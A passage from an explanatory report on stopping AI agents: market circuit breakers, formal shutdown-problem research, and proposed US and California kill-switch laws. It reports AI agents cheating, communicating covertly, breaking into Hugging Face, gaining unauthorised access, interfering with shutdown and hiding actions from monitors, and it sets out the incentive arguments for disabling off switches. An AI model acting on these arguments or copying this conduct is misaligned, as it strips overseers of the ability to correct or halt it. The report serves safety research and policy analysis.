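Isolating the agents may not be enough if other agents can still read their work. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that shared memory makes a compromise much harder to undo. A breaker could hide a cheat from the shared record, but Vaid did not test whether that stops the cheat from spreading.

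At restart, replacing the isolated agents would probably be safer than reconnecting them. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

### Who would run the market

A market's operator would control every agent's identity, access and money, so whoever took control of the operator could switch off the safeguards or use them against others. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people or the agents themselves might do this. It calls for several independent bodies with the authority to investigate and intervene, but does not say who should operate the market. If the operator were a company that earned a fee on each transaction, it would lose money whenever it halted trading.

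Agents might trade outside the market. Safety checks take time and computing power, so an agent outside the market could undercut one inside it. The DeepMind researchers hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, while Tomašev and colleagues suggest that governments could ban transactions with unregistered ones. Such a ban would have to apply in many countries, or agents could move to one without it. The July agents communicated in ways their operator had not intended, so registration alone would not reveal every exchange.

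### When a halt causes new failures

Halting part of a market can disrupt the rest. If a breaker stops the agent that extracts revenue figures for a financial report, the agent that analyses trends has no new figures to analyse. It may wait, use old figures or keep repeating its request. Anthropic observed excessive repeated requests when agents had to share a system with limited capacity. Some agents requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run the agents made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

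A breaker could reduce this risk by telling the other agents about the halt and limiting how often they may retry. It could also let them resume requests gradually, since thousands of waiting requests might otherwise arrive at once. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that the market should keep a record of every task an agent has passed to other agents, so that overseers can stop those tasks as well. The record could also show overseers which agents depend on the one they are about to halt.

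A halt can create the condition it is supposed to prevent. In the two-firm market, suspending one firm gave the other a monopoly until the suspension ended. A fine would avoid this, but it would not stop an agent that was doing immediate damage.

### What remains a design

Researchers have tested fines, suspensions, breakers on individual agents and warnings between agents, but only in simulations or controlled experiments. The market-wide pause, the hidden triggers and the gateways between smaller markets are still only designs. The DeepMind researchers say many of their measures need further development before anyone can use them.

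Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots with a narrow purpose, such as managing a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. Such a pilot could include deliberately halting one part of the market to see how many other agents stop working.

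## Whether a capable system would let itself be switched off

A circuit breaker is useless if the system it is meant to stop can disable it first. A long-standing objection to off switches is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to disable them, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is stopped. Researchers have removed that reason in mathematical models, but each method depends on conditions that may not hold for a real agent.

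### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might control thinking machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments", as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues recount in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) explains that a machine might prevent this even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself, because staying switched on helps with nearly every goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" makes the same point.

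Suppose a robot scores 1 for each coffee it delivers, and people switch it off on 10% of its trips. Its average score is 0.9 per trip. Disabling the switch would raise that to 1, so a robot that always chose the highest score would disable the switch if it could do so with little effort.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the same reasoning to changes in a system's goal. A system that maximises one goal will usually achieve less of that goal if its programmers replace it with another. The system therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even if it can tell that they meant to give it the other goal all along. The paper calls a system "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists correction. Such a system lets its programmers stop or alter it, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and ensures that any agents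 it creates are corrigible too.

The objection is less conclusive for a system with several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may also value respecting people's wishes, and that a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a well-known proof that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, arguing that facts about most goals reveal little about how a particular agent will behave.

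Some models interfered with their own shutdown in tests that Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. But Thorstad notes that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in a follow-up with three leading models.

### Making a system indifferent to its switch

Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would make a system shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Rewarding the system for shutting down is the obvious approach, but the right size of reward is hard to set. If the system expects 100 points from continuing to run and 20 from shutting down, it gains by blocking the button. If shutting down earns 150, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

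Setting both rewards at 100 works only until the system's prospects change. A method called utility indifference keeps adjusting the shutdown reward so that, if the button is pressed, the system gets the reward it would have expected had the button not been pressed. Soares and colleagues found two serious flaws in this method.

One problem is that a system that expects full compensation for being switched off has no reason to keep its switch working. If it writes software to control the machines on a building site, it won't spend even a second making them obey the stop button.

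The other flaw is that the system may press the button itself to avoid a low score. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the reward without a press is always 10. Because the adjustment gives the system the same 10 after a press, building the arm doubles its expected score.

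### The off-switch game

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues models a machine that tries to maximise value for a person but is uncertain what that person values. The machine has an available action worth *U* to the person. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

| The machine's choice | If the person would allow the action | If the person would stop it |
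|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | *U* | 0 |

A perfectly informed person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over the machine's probability distribution for *U*. Without the person, the machine can get at most max(E[*U*], 0), by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Waiting is never worse, because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0 in every case, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0.

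Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.8 to *U* = +10 and probability 0.2 to *U* = −20. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person stops the action if it is harmful. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even though it estimates that its action is probably good.

### When the person makes mistakes

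Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Waiting is worth more than acting, which is worth 4, only when the error rate *e* is below one third. At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 6.8, but at 50% it is worth only 2, so the machine would do better to bypass the switch.

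False triggers can make bypassing the switch the better choice, but missed triggers alone can't. If the person stops a good action with probability *f* and allows a bad one with probability *m*, waiting is worth 8(1 − *f*) − 4*m*. If the person never stops a good action but misses every bad one, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting. If the person catches every bad action but also stops 60% of the good ones, waiting is worth 3.2, less than acting.

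Frequent false triggers therefore weaken the machine's reason to accept the switch. Its choice resembles the earlier rule for when a halt is worthwhile, but depends on the machine's own estimates. If its estimate of the probability that the action is good rises to 99%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it will accept the switch only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. That estimate may be too high, and people most need to be able to stop a machine when it is overconfident.

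Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

σ²*r* − |μ|*c*,

where *r* is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting looks better when the machine is less certain and when the person's decisions depend more closely on the action's value. The researchers give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

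### What the result assumes

The biggest assumption is that the machine is trying to maximise value for the person. If training has given it some other goal, uncertainty about the person's wishes gives it no reason to wait.

Uncertainty may not help either if the programmers have misdescribed what the system should learn. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that maximises people's internal satisfaction but has to find out what produces it. The system might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist when people try to switch it off to avoid being drugged. Its programmers expected their complaints to correct it, but it treats the complaints only as information about their current satisfaction.

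In the off-switch game, a machine gains less by deferring to people as it learns, and the gain approaches zero as its uncertainty does. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, it has no more reason to defer to them, even if its conclusions are wrong.

The game has only one round, and the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. Waiting also has no penalty in the game. In the example above, if delay reduced the value of waiting by more than 4, acting would be better even if the person never made a mistake.

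The person may also have less information than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who see only part of the situation. A sensible person might stop a server-repair agent from deleting a file because she doesn't know it is a duplicate, which would be a false trigger based on the agent's information.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the original game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics, and calls the bell curve and the original model of human error typically unrealistic.

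Designers can't simply make a machine very uncertain to keep it obedient. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, making the machine more uncertain than the evidence justified gave it a stronger reason to wait but also made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

An agent that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid being switched off without reasoning about the switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. This lowers the robot's average reward for going outside to 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather have the boxes carried in.

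Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour and try to stop the agent from learning anything from it. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually behaves as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the reward each action leads to. When the robot goes outside, Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available there, which is carrying a box. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, so a forced shutdown makes going outside look worse. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it replaces the forced action in its calculation with one the agent would have chosen itself.

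One condition is that the agent keeps exploring every situation indefinitely. If people always interrupted it in the same place, it could never learn what happens there, so the proofs require it to ignore some stop commands, though fewer over time. For their most general agent, Orseau and Armstrong set the chance of ignoring a command after *t* steps at 1/log(*t* + 1). After a million steps, that chance is still about 7%, which would be unacceptable in an emergency stop.

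The approach also assumes that the designers have given the agent the right reward. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether the approach extends easily to "policy-search" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers often use these methods to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong also note that an agent facing a scheduled shutdown, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, should prepare for it. A safely interruptible agent acts as if no interruption were coming, so it might start a delicate job at 1:59.

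### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks what preferences would produce an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest such an agent is difficult to design.

Under the first theorem's six conditions, an agent that prefers that the button stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause it. The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a run of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of options consistently,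 it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run and so has a reason to influence the button.

According to Thornley's third theorem, an agent that will accept a worse result now for a better one later will, in some cases, do the same to influence whether someone later presses the shutdown button. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up for that influence, but patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

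One of the six conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. Thorstad objects that an agent that respected people's wishes would care about the tampering itself. Thornley replies that developers can't yet be confident of training an aversion to tampering strong and general enough to cover every likely situation.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

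Thornley's own solution drops the requirement that an agent can rank every pair of options. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths. Thornley compares this to someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint but has no preference between either and pistachio.

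He illustrates the effect with an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. By resisting shutdown, the agent gives up one paperclip but becomes much more likely to keep running for a long time.

| | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

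An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each run length is and compares the options one length at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether the run is short or long, so it allows shutdown. The proposal's main attraction is that this argument works even though nobody wanted the agent to have its goal. Thornley calls the proposal a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

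The argument works only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. If copying itself to a hundred computers made an agent faster as well as harder to stop, it could make the copies for the speed alone. The proposal also leaves out other parts of corrigibility, such as repairing safety measures and letting people modify the agent.

To train such agents, developers lower the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose lengths at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked for simple agents moving around a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models, which then influenced their own shutdown less often.

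Thorstad argues that the method makes agents much less useful when a longer run would benefit everyone. In his version of the grid game, an agent collects coins and can press a button to get more time. If a short run yielded 1 coin and a long run 100, an ordinary agent would press the button and collect 100. An agent trained to choose each length half the time would average 50.5. Thorstad thinks developers should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting such losses.

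### Switches that don't need the system's cooperation

All these approaches try to make a system cooperate with its off switch, but some switches work without the system's cooperation. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that doesn't know people can shut it down and couldn't prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. If a more capable agent knows about its switch and can interfere with it, whether it stops may also depend on what the agent wants.

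One product can contain both kinds of switch. Summer Yue's typed orders to stop needed her email agent's cooperation, but killing its processes did not. Cancelling an agent's credentials or disabling the chips it runs on doesn't need its cooperation either. Similarly, the mathematical model in *Human Control* (2023) treats the system's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events. It counts the shutdown as complete only when any agents the system has created have stopped too.

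A switch that doesn't need the agent's cooperation, such as one that cuts the power, can still fail if the agent has acted beforehand, for example by copying itself elsewhere or persuading the person in charge not to use the switch. The agent's incentives therefore still matter, but they matter less if it can't reach the switch, doesn't know what triggers it and has no way to copy itself.

Stopping safely may also require more cooperation from a system than simply stopping. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system putting up a building. If it stops controlling the heavy machinery as soon as someone presses the shutdown button, it could endanger people nearby. If it first has to take down what it has built, parts of the system must keep running for hours or days.

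## The US AI Kill Switch Act

No federal law requires AI companies to have an off switch that works without an agent's cooperation. On July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, two members of the House of Representatives proposed one in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). They were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill, H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency.

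PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill as in committee, and neither chamber had passed it by early December 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, although its supporters could reintroduce it.

### Which companies and models fall under the bill

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 an hour per AI chip, $100 million pays for 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for about 104 days. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same chip-hours would cost $50 million, and an equally capable model would fall outside the law. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which could correct for falling prices. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the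 most powerful AI models* reports that the department would do so through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

To be covered, a company must also run such a model or a system that incorporates one, offer the technology to third parties, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

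A software firm that earns $600 million a year from a hospital scheduling program could therefore fall under the bill even if the program runs on another company's model, though a hospital that only uses the program would not. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says this goes further than the state laws passed so far, but that few companies will reach the revenue threshold.

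The revenue test also delays coverage. A start-up that releases its first model in February and earns $2 billion from it by December would not fall under the bill until January, however dangerous the model is. Lieu has said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### What a company must be able to stop

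Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require each company to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the technology
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a covered incident or of a breach of the law or the terms of service
- shut the technology down

The AI Kill Switch Act does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference. The difference may come from the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes software and hardware that operate autonomously by using AI. Under that definition, shutting down an agent could mean closing its harness and any programs it has started, which might keep running if only inference stopped.

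The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow inference, limit users' access or give the model fewer chips. It might disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It might also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary could decide to require none of these measures.

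The bill does not require companies to practise using their switches, though the Secretary's rules could require it. The department's voluntary standards for shutting down a model are due 180 days after enactment, so companies may have to follow the binding rules for three months without that guidance. Bhargava expects some opposition because the controls are costly to build and existing systems don't necessarily have them.

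The bill also does not count a failure caused by a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This allowance makes sense for a fault found in a drill, but read literally, it might also excuse a company whose switch fails during an emergency.

### The four covered incidents

The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

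1. interference with, or sabotage of, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down
2. conduct by the technology that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage
3. concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
4. a loss-of-control scenario

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The four examples given are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the technology's own model weights. None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming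 means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which is too slow to trigger an emergency order. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on July 20, so a report would have been due by August 4, twelve days after the company believed it had shut down every use of the research model. Moran has introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act with a seven-day deadline, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

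### Triggers that come too late or too easily

The trigger for deaths and damage applies only after the harm has happened. Knight Capital's faulty software lost an average of about $10 million a minute in 2012, so an agent doing damage at that rate would reach $100 million in about ten minutes. Officials would probably need much longer just to add up the losses, and by then an order could only prevent further damage.

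The triggers for concealment and loss of control can apply earlier because they don't require any harm. If an agent obtained its own model weights, the government could order a halt before the agent copied them.

But minor misbehaviour can meet the same definitions. A coding agent that leaves a failed test out of its log so that a monitor doesn't see it has concealed an action. An agent that changes a setting without permission to finish a task sooner may have altered an operating rule. If a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 involves a small concealment like the first, the company must report 100 covered incidents a day.

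Frequent minor incidents would also weaken the limit on emergency orders, because the Secretary could find a covered incident at almost any large company on almost any day. The only remaining limit would be that an order must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary would judge that too. A severity threshold for concealment and loss of control would reduce the problem. For example, concealment could count only if it hides an attempt to gain access or cause damage.

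The triggers may also miss a serious vulnerability that nobody has exploited yet. In June, for example, the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government feared that people could use it to make Fable 5 find software flaws and write code to exploit them. A jailbreak that had caused no damage would probably not be a covered incident, because a model that does what a malicious user asks has not necessarily hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. The bill mentions "credible risk" only in describing the graduated measures, not among the conditions for an emergency order.

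### Would the July attack count?

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill addresses the problems caused by both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The OpenAI agents' behaviour fits the definition of loss of control well, but they were taking a cybersecurity test at the time.

The attack arguably took place outside the test, because breaking into Hugging Face wasn't part of it. The bill's definition of red-teaming partly supports this reading, since it requires a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Because a controlled environment is part of what distinguishes red-teaming from other structured testing, a court could conclude that other tests don't need one. OpenAI could then argue that everything its agents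 did during the evaluation was exempt.

The exclusion could also have the odd result that the agents' early messages count as an incident but the later break-in does not. The agents first left one another messages during a training run in May, and training is not obviously a kind of testing.

The same problem affects other cases that supporters cite. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents since April, all during testing, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. An outside vendor had mistakenly given the models internet access.

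Excluding tests makes sense because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they might test less if every result could lead to a report or a shutdown order. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the July attack by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

### Models used only inside a company

Most of the agents in the July attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. Whether the bill covers an unreleased model depends on the meaning of "such technology". A company falls under the bill if it offers "such technology" to third parties and earns at least $500 million from it. If each model has to meet these conditions separately, an internal model never will, because it has no outside users and no revenue.

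On a broader reading, a company that is covered because of one public model must be able to stop all its models that cost more than $100 million to develop. The bill could then apply to OpenAI's research model if it cost more than that. A company that made none of its models public would be exempt on either reading.

Lieu's description supports the narrower reading, or at least a focus on released models. He compared the bill to crash tests for cars and told CNBC that it would apply after a company completed a model and found a serious flaw. A completed model can still be internal, but the press release also refers to "a deployed AI model". The department could settle the question through rules, since the Secretary may revise both definitions.

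### How an emergency order would work

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order may require any of the four stopping actions, or another action that is proportionate to the incident.

The company must then carry out the order, keep the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site or examining the records. It must also report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

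The Commerce Department's June letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). If the Secretary of Homeland Security issued an order under the bill at the same time on a Friday, the company could challenge it as follows.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 5:21 p.m. | The company's 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider run out |
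| The following Friday | If the company applied on Sunday, the Secretary's five days to decide run out, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | The company's time to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. for a review runs out |

The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it. This is necessary in a real emergency, because an agent could do a great deal of damage in a week. If the alarm is false, though, the company could be offline for a week before the Secretary has to respond. The company may go to court sooner, but the bill does not specify how quickly the court must decide or whether it may suspend the order in the meantime.

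A company that disobeys an emergency order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. The department can impose fines only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue. For one that earns $50 billion a year, it is about 15% of one day's revenue, so paying the fine could cost less than stopping. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

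The bill does not specify when an order expires, what a company must fix before restarting its model, or who must approve the restart. After 48 hours, the company can no longer ask the Secretary to reconsider, even if it repairs the fault on the third day. The Secretary could presumably lift the order at any time, but is not required to.

### The sponsors' case

Lieu and Moran mainly argue that no law requires developers of powerful models to be able to intervene when a model starts to behave dangerously. The lack of a kill switch becomes more dangerous as companies give agents control of financial transactions and transport systems. The press release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to have this ability. The poll covered whether companies should have a switch, which is less contentious than when the government may use it.

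Supporters also expect the bill to help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, thinks companies that can stop their agents will win customers and enter riskier markets sooner. Bhargava reports that companies are already asking for similar controls in their contracts with AI suppliers. If demand is strong enough, though, the largest developers may build the switches without a law.

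A better argument for the emergency power is that the government has already shut down a model without such a power. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. The bill would at least name the official responsible, define the triggers and let the company appeal. But it leaves export law unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still issue another order like the one in June.

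### Who decides, what stops and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers' proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who orders the halt, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The article appeared in October in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

The AI Kill Switch Act is clearest about who decides, but it would have one political appointee make the finding, issue the order and rule on the first appeal. An administration could use that power to pressure a company it disliked. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that, before the June order, the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its models. That shows why a company might want a quick decision from someone outside the administration, though it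 doesn't show that the order was a punishment.

The bill is less clear about what an order would stop. It does not mention modified copies of a model or copies on other companies' machines. In Colgan and colleagues' example of the mid-sized firm's agent, the firm adapted a model it had licensed from a developer. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the firm probably earns too little to fall under the bill. An order to the developer could shut down its own service for every customer while the dangerous agent kept running.

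Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. They list four reasons why a developer might fail to stop its own system: it is unwilling, it is unable, the agent has compromised its systems, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. The bill's fines help with unwillingness, and its requirement that developers be able to stop their systems helps with some cases of inability. The bill does little about an agent that has falsified the records everyone relies on.

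The bill's rules on evidence are its weakest. The Secretary has to determine that an incident has occurred, but the bill sets no standard of proof and doesn't require the Secretary to publish the reasons. Non-public information that companies submit is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Some secrecy is justified because a published report could show attackers how to repeat an incident, but a hospital that lost access to a model might never learn why.

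### The cost of stopping a widely used model

*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) cites British lawmakers, who pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when the June shutdown took it offline. There was no warning or transition period. CEPA, a think tank, adds that the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks but hurt the people who defend against them. Fable 5 returned worldwide after 19 days, while Mythos 5 returned only to about 100 vetted US institutions.

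Maldonado expects careful customers to respond by splitting their work between suppliers and hesitating to use the most capable American models for critical tasks. Foreign customers may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no US authority can recall. She argues that the government should normally privately tell the company about the flaw, give it time to fix it and escalate only if that fails. The government should also check whether other models have the same dangerous ability, because if they do, stopping one model sends users elsewhere without making anyone safer.

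Under the bill, an order could target a single pattern of use, such as writing code that exploits software flaws. An order that narrow might have kept the hospitals online in June. But the bill requires an order to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and does not mention the harm the halt itself would do. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but has no explicit duty to do so when issuing an order.

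Suppose 10,000 organisations rely on a model and each loses $20,000 for every day without it. A shutdown then costs $200 million a day, twice the damage threshold for a covered incident, and $1.4 billion over a week. If the danger would otherwise cause $5 billion of damage, the earlier rule for worthwhile halts justifies a week's shutdown only when its probability is above about 22%. If backups cut the week's cost by 90%, to $140 million, a probability of about 2.7% is enough. Besides protecting hospitals, good backups therefore let the government act on much weaker evidence.

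The bill does little to ensure that such backups exist. The Secretary only has to consider measures such as the ability to move users to a backup. Any such requirement would apply to AI companies, not to the hospitals and utilities that depend on them. Those users also can't appeal against an order.

An earlier version of the same model may also share its fault. Anthropic maintained that people could reproduce the June jailbreak on other models already in use, so even a rival's model might not have been a safe replacement. A hospital that has practised a fallback procedure without AI is better protected, though it will probably work more slowly.

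The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) associates the bill with science fiction scenarios. Its title overstates the danger of the bill as written, but a switch that can stop thousands of organisations' systems would be a valuable target for attackers. The bill does not specifically require companies to protect the switch against misuse. The voluntary standards could recommend safeguards, such as having two people approve each shutdown.

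### Shutdown powers in other federal bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill in September, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, citing risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. The bill can still go through the normal process.

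Two newer proposals would let the government stop a model before its release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency halting orders, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

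| Bill | Shutdown power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a halt after a covered incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers must build in a shutdown mechanism | Not passed; Paul blocked the shortcut in September |
| MONITOR Act | The government can refuse to approve a release | Introduced in the Senate |
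| SAFE AI Act | The Secretary of Commerce can block a release or order an emergency halt | Discussion draft |

Requiring approval before release avoids much of the disruption of a sudden shutdown, because no hospital yet depends on the model. Approval can't address dangers that appear only later, so an emergency power would still be useful. The SAFE AI Act combines approval with an emergency power and would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. This testing would cover OpenAI's research model more clearly than the AI Kill Switch Act does.

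The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could order a halt without the test results those measures are meant to provide.

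## California's plan for state shutdown orders

In August 2024, two years before the federal bills, California's Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, which would have required an off switch for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. After the attack on Hugging Face, Newsom asked state agencies how to require such a switch. On November 18, 2026, his administration recommended that the state also have the power to order a shutdown.

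### The "full shutdown" clause of 2024

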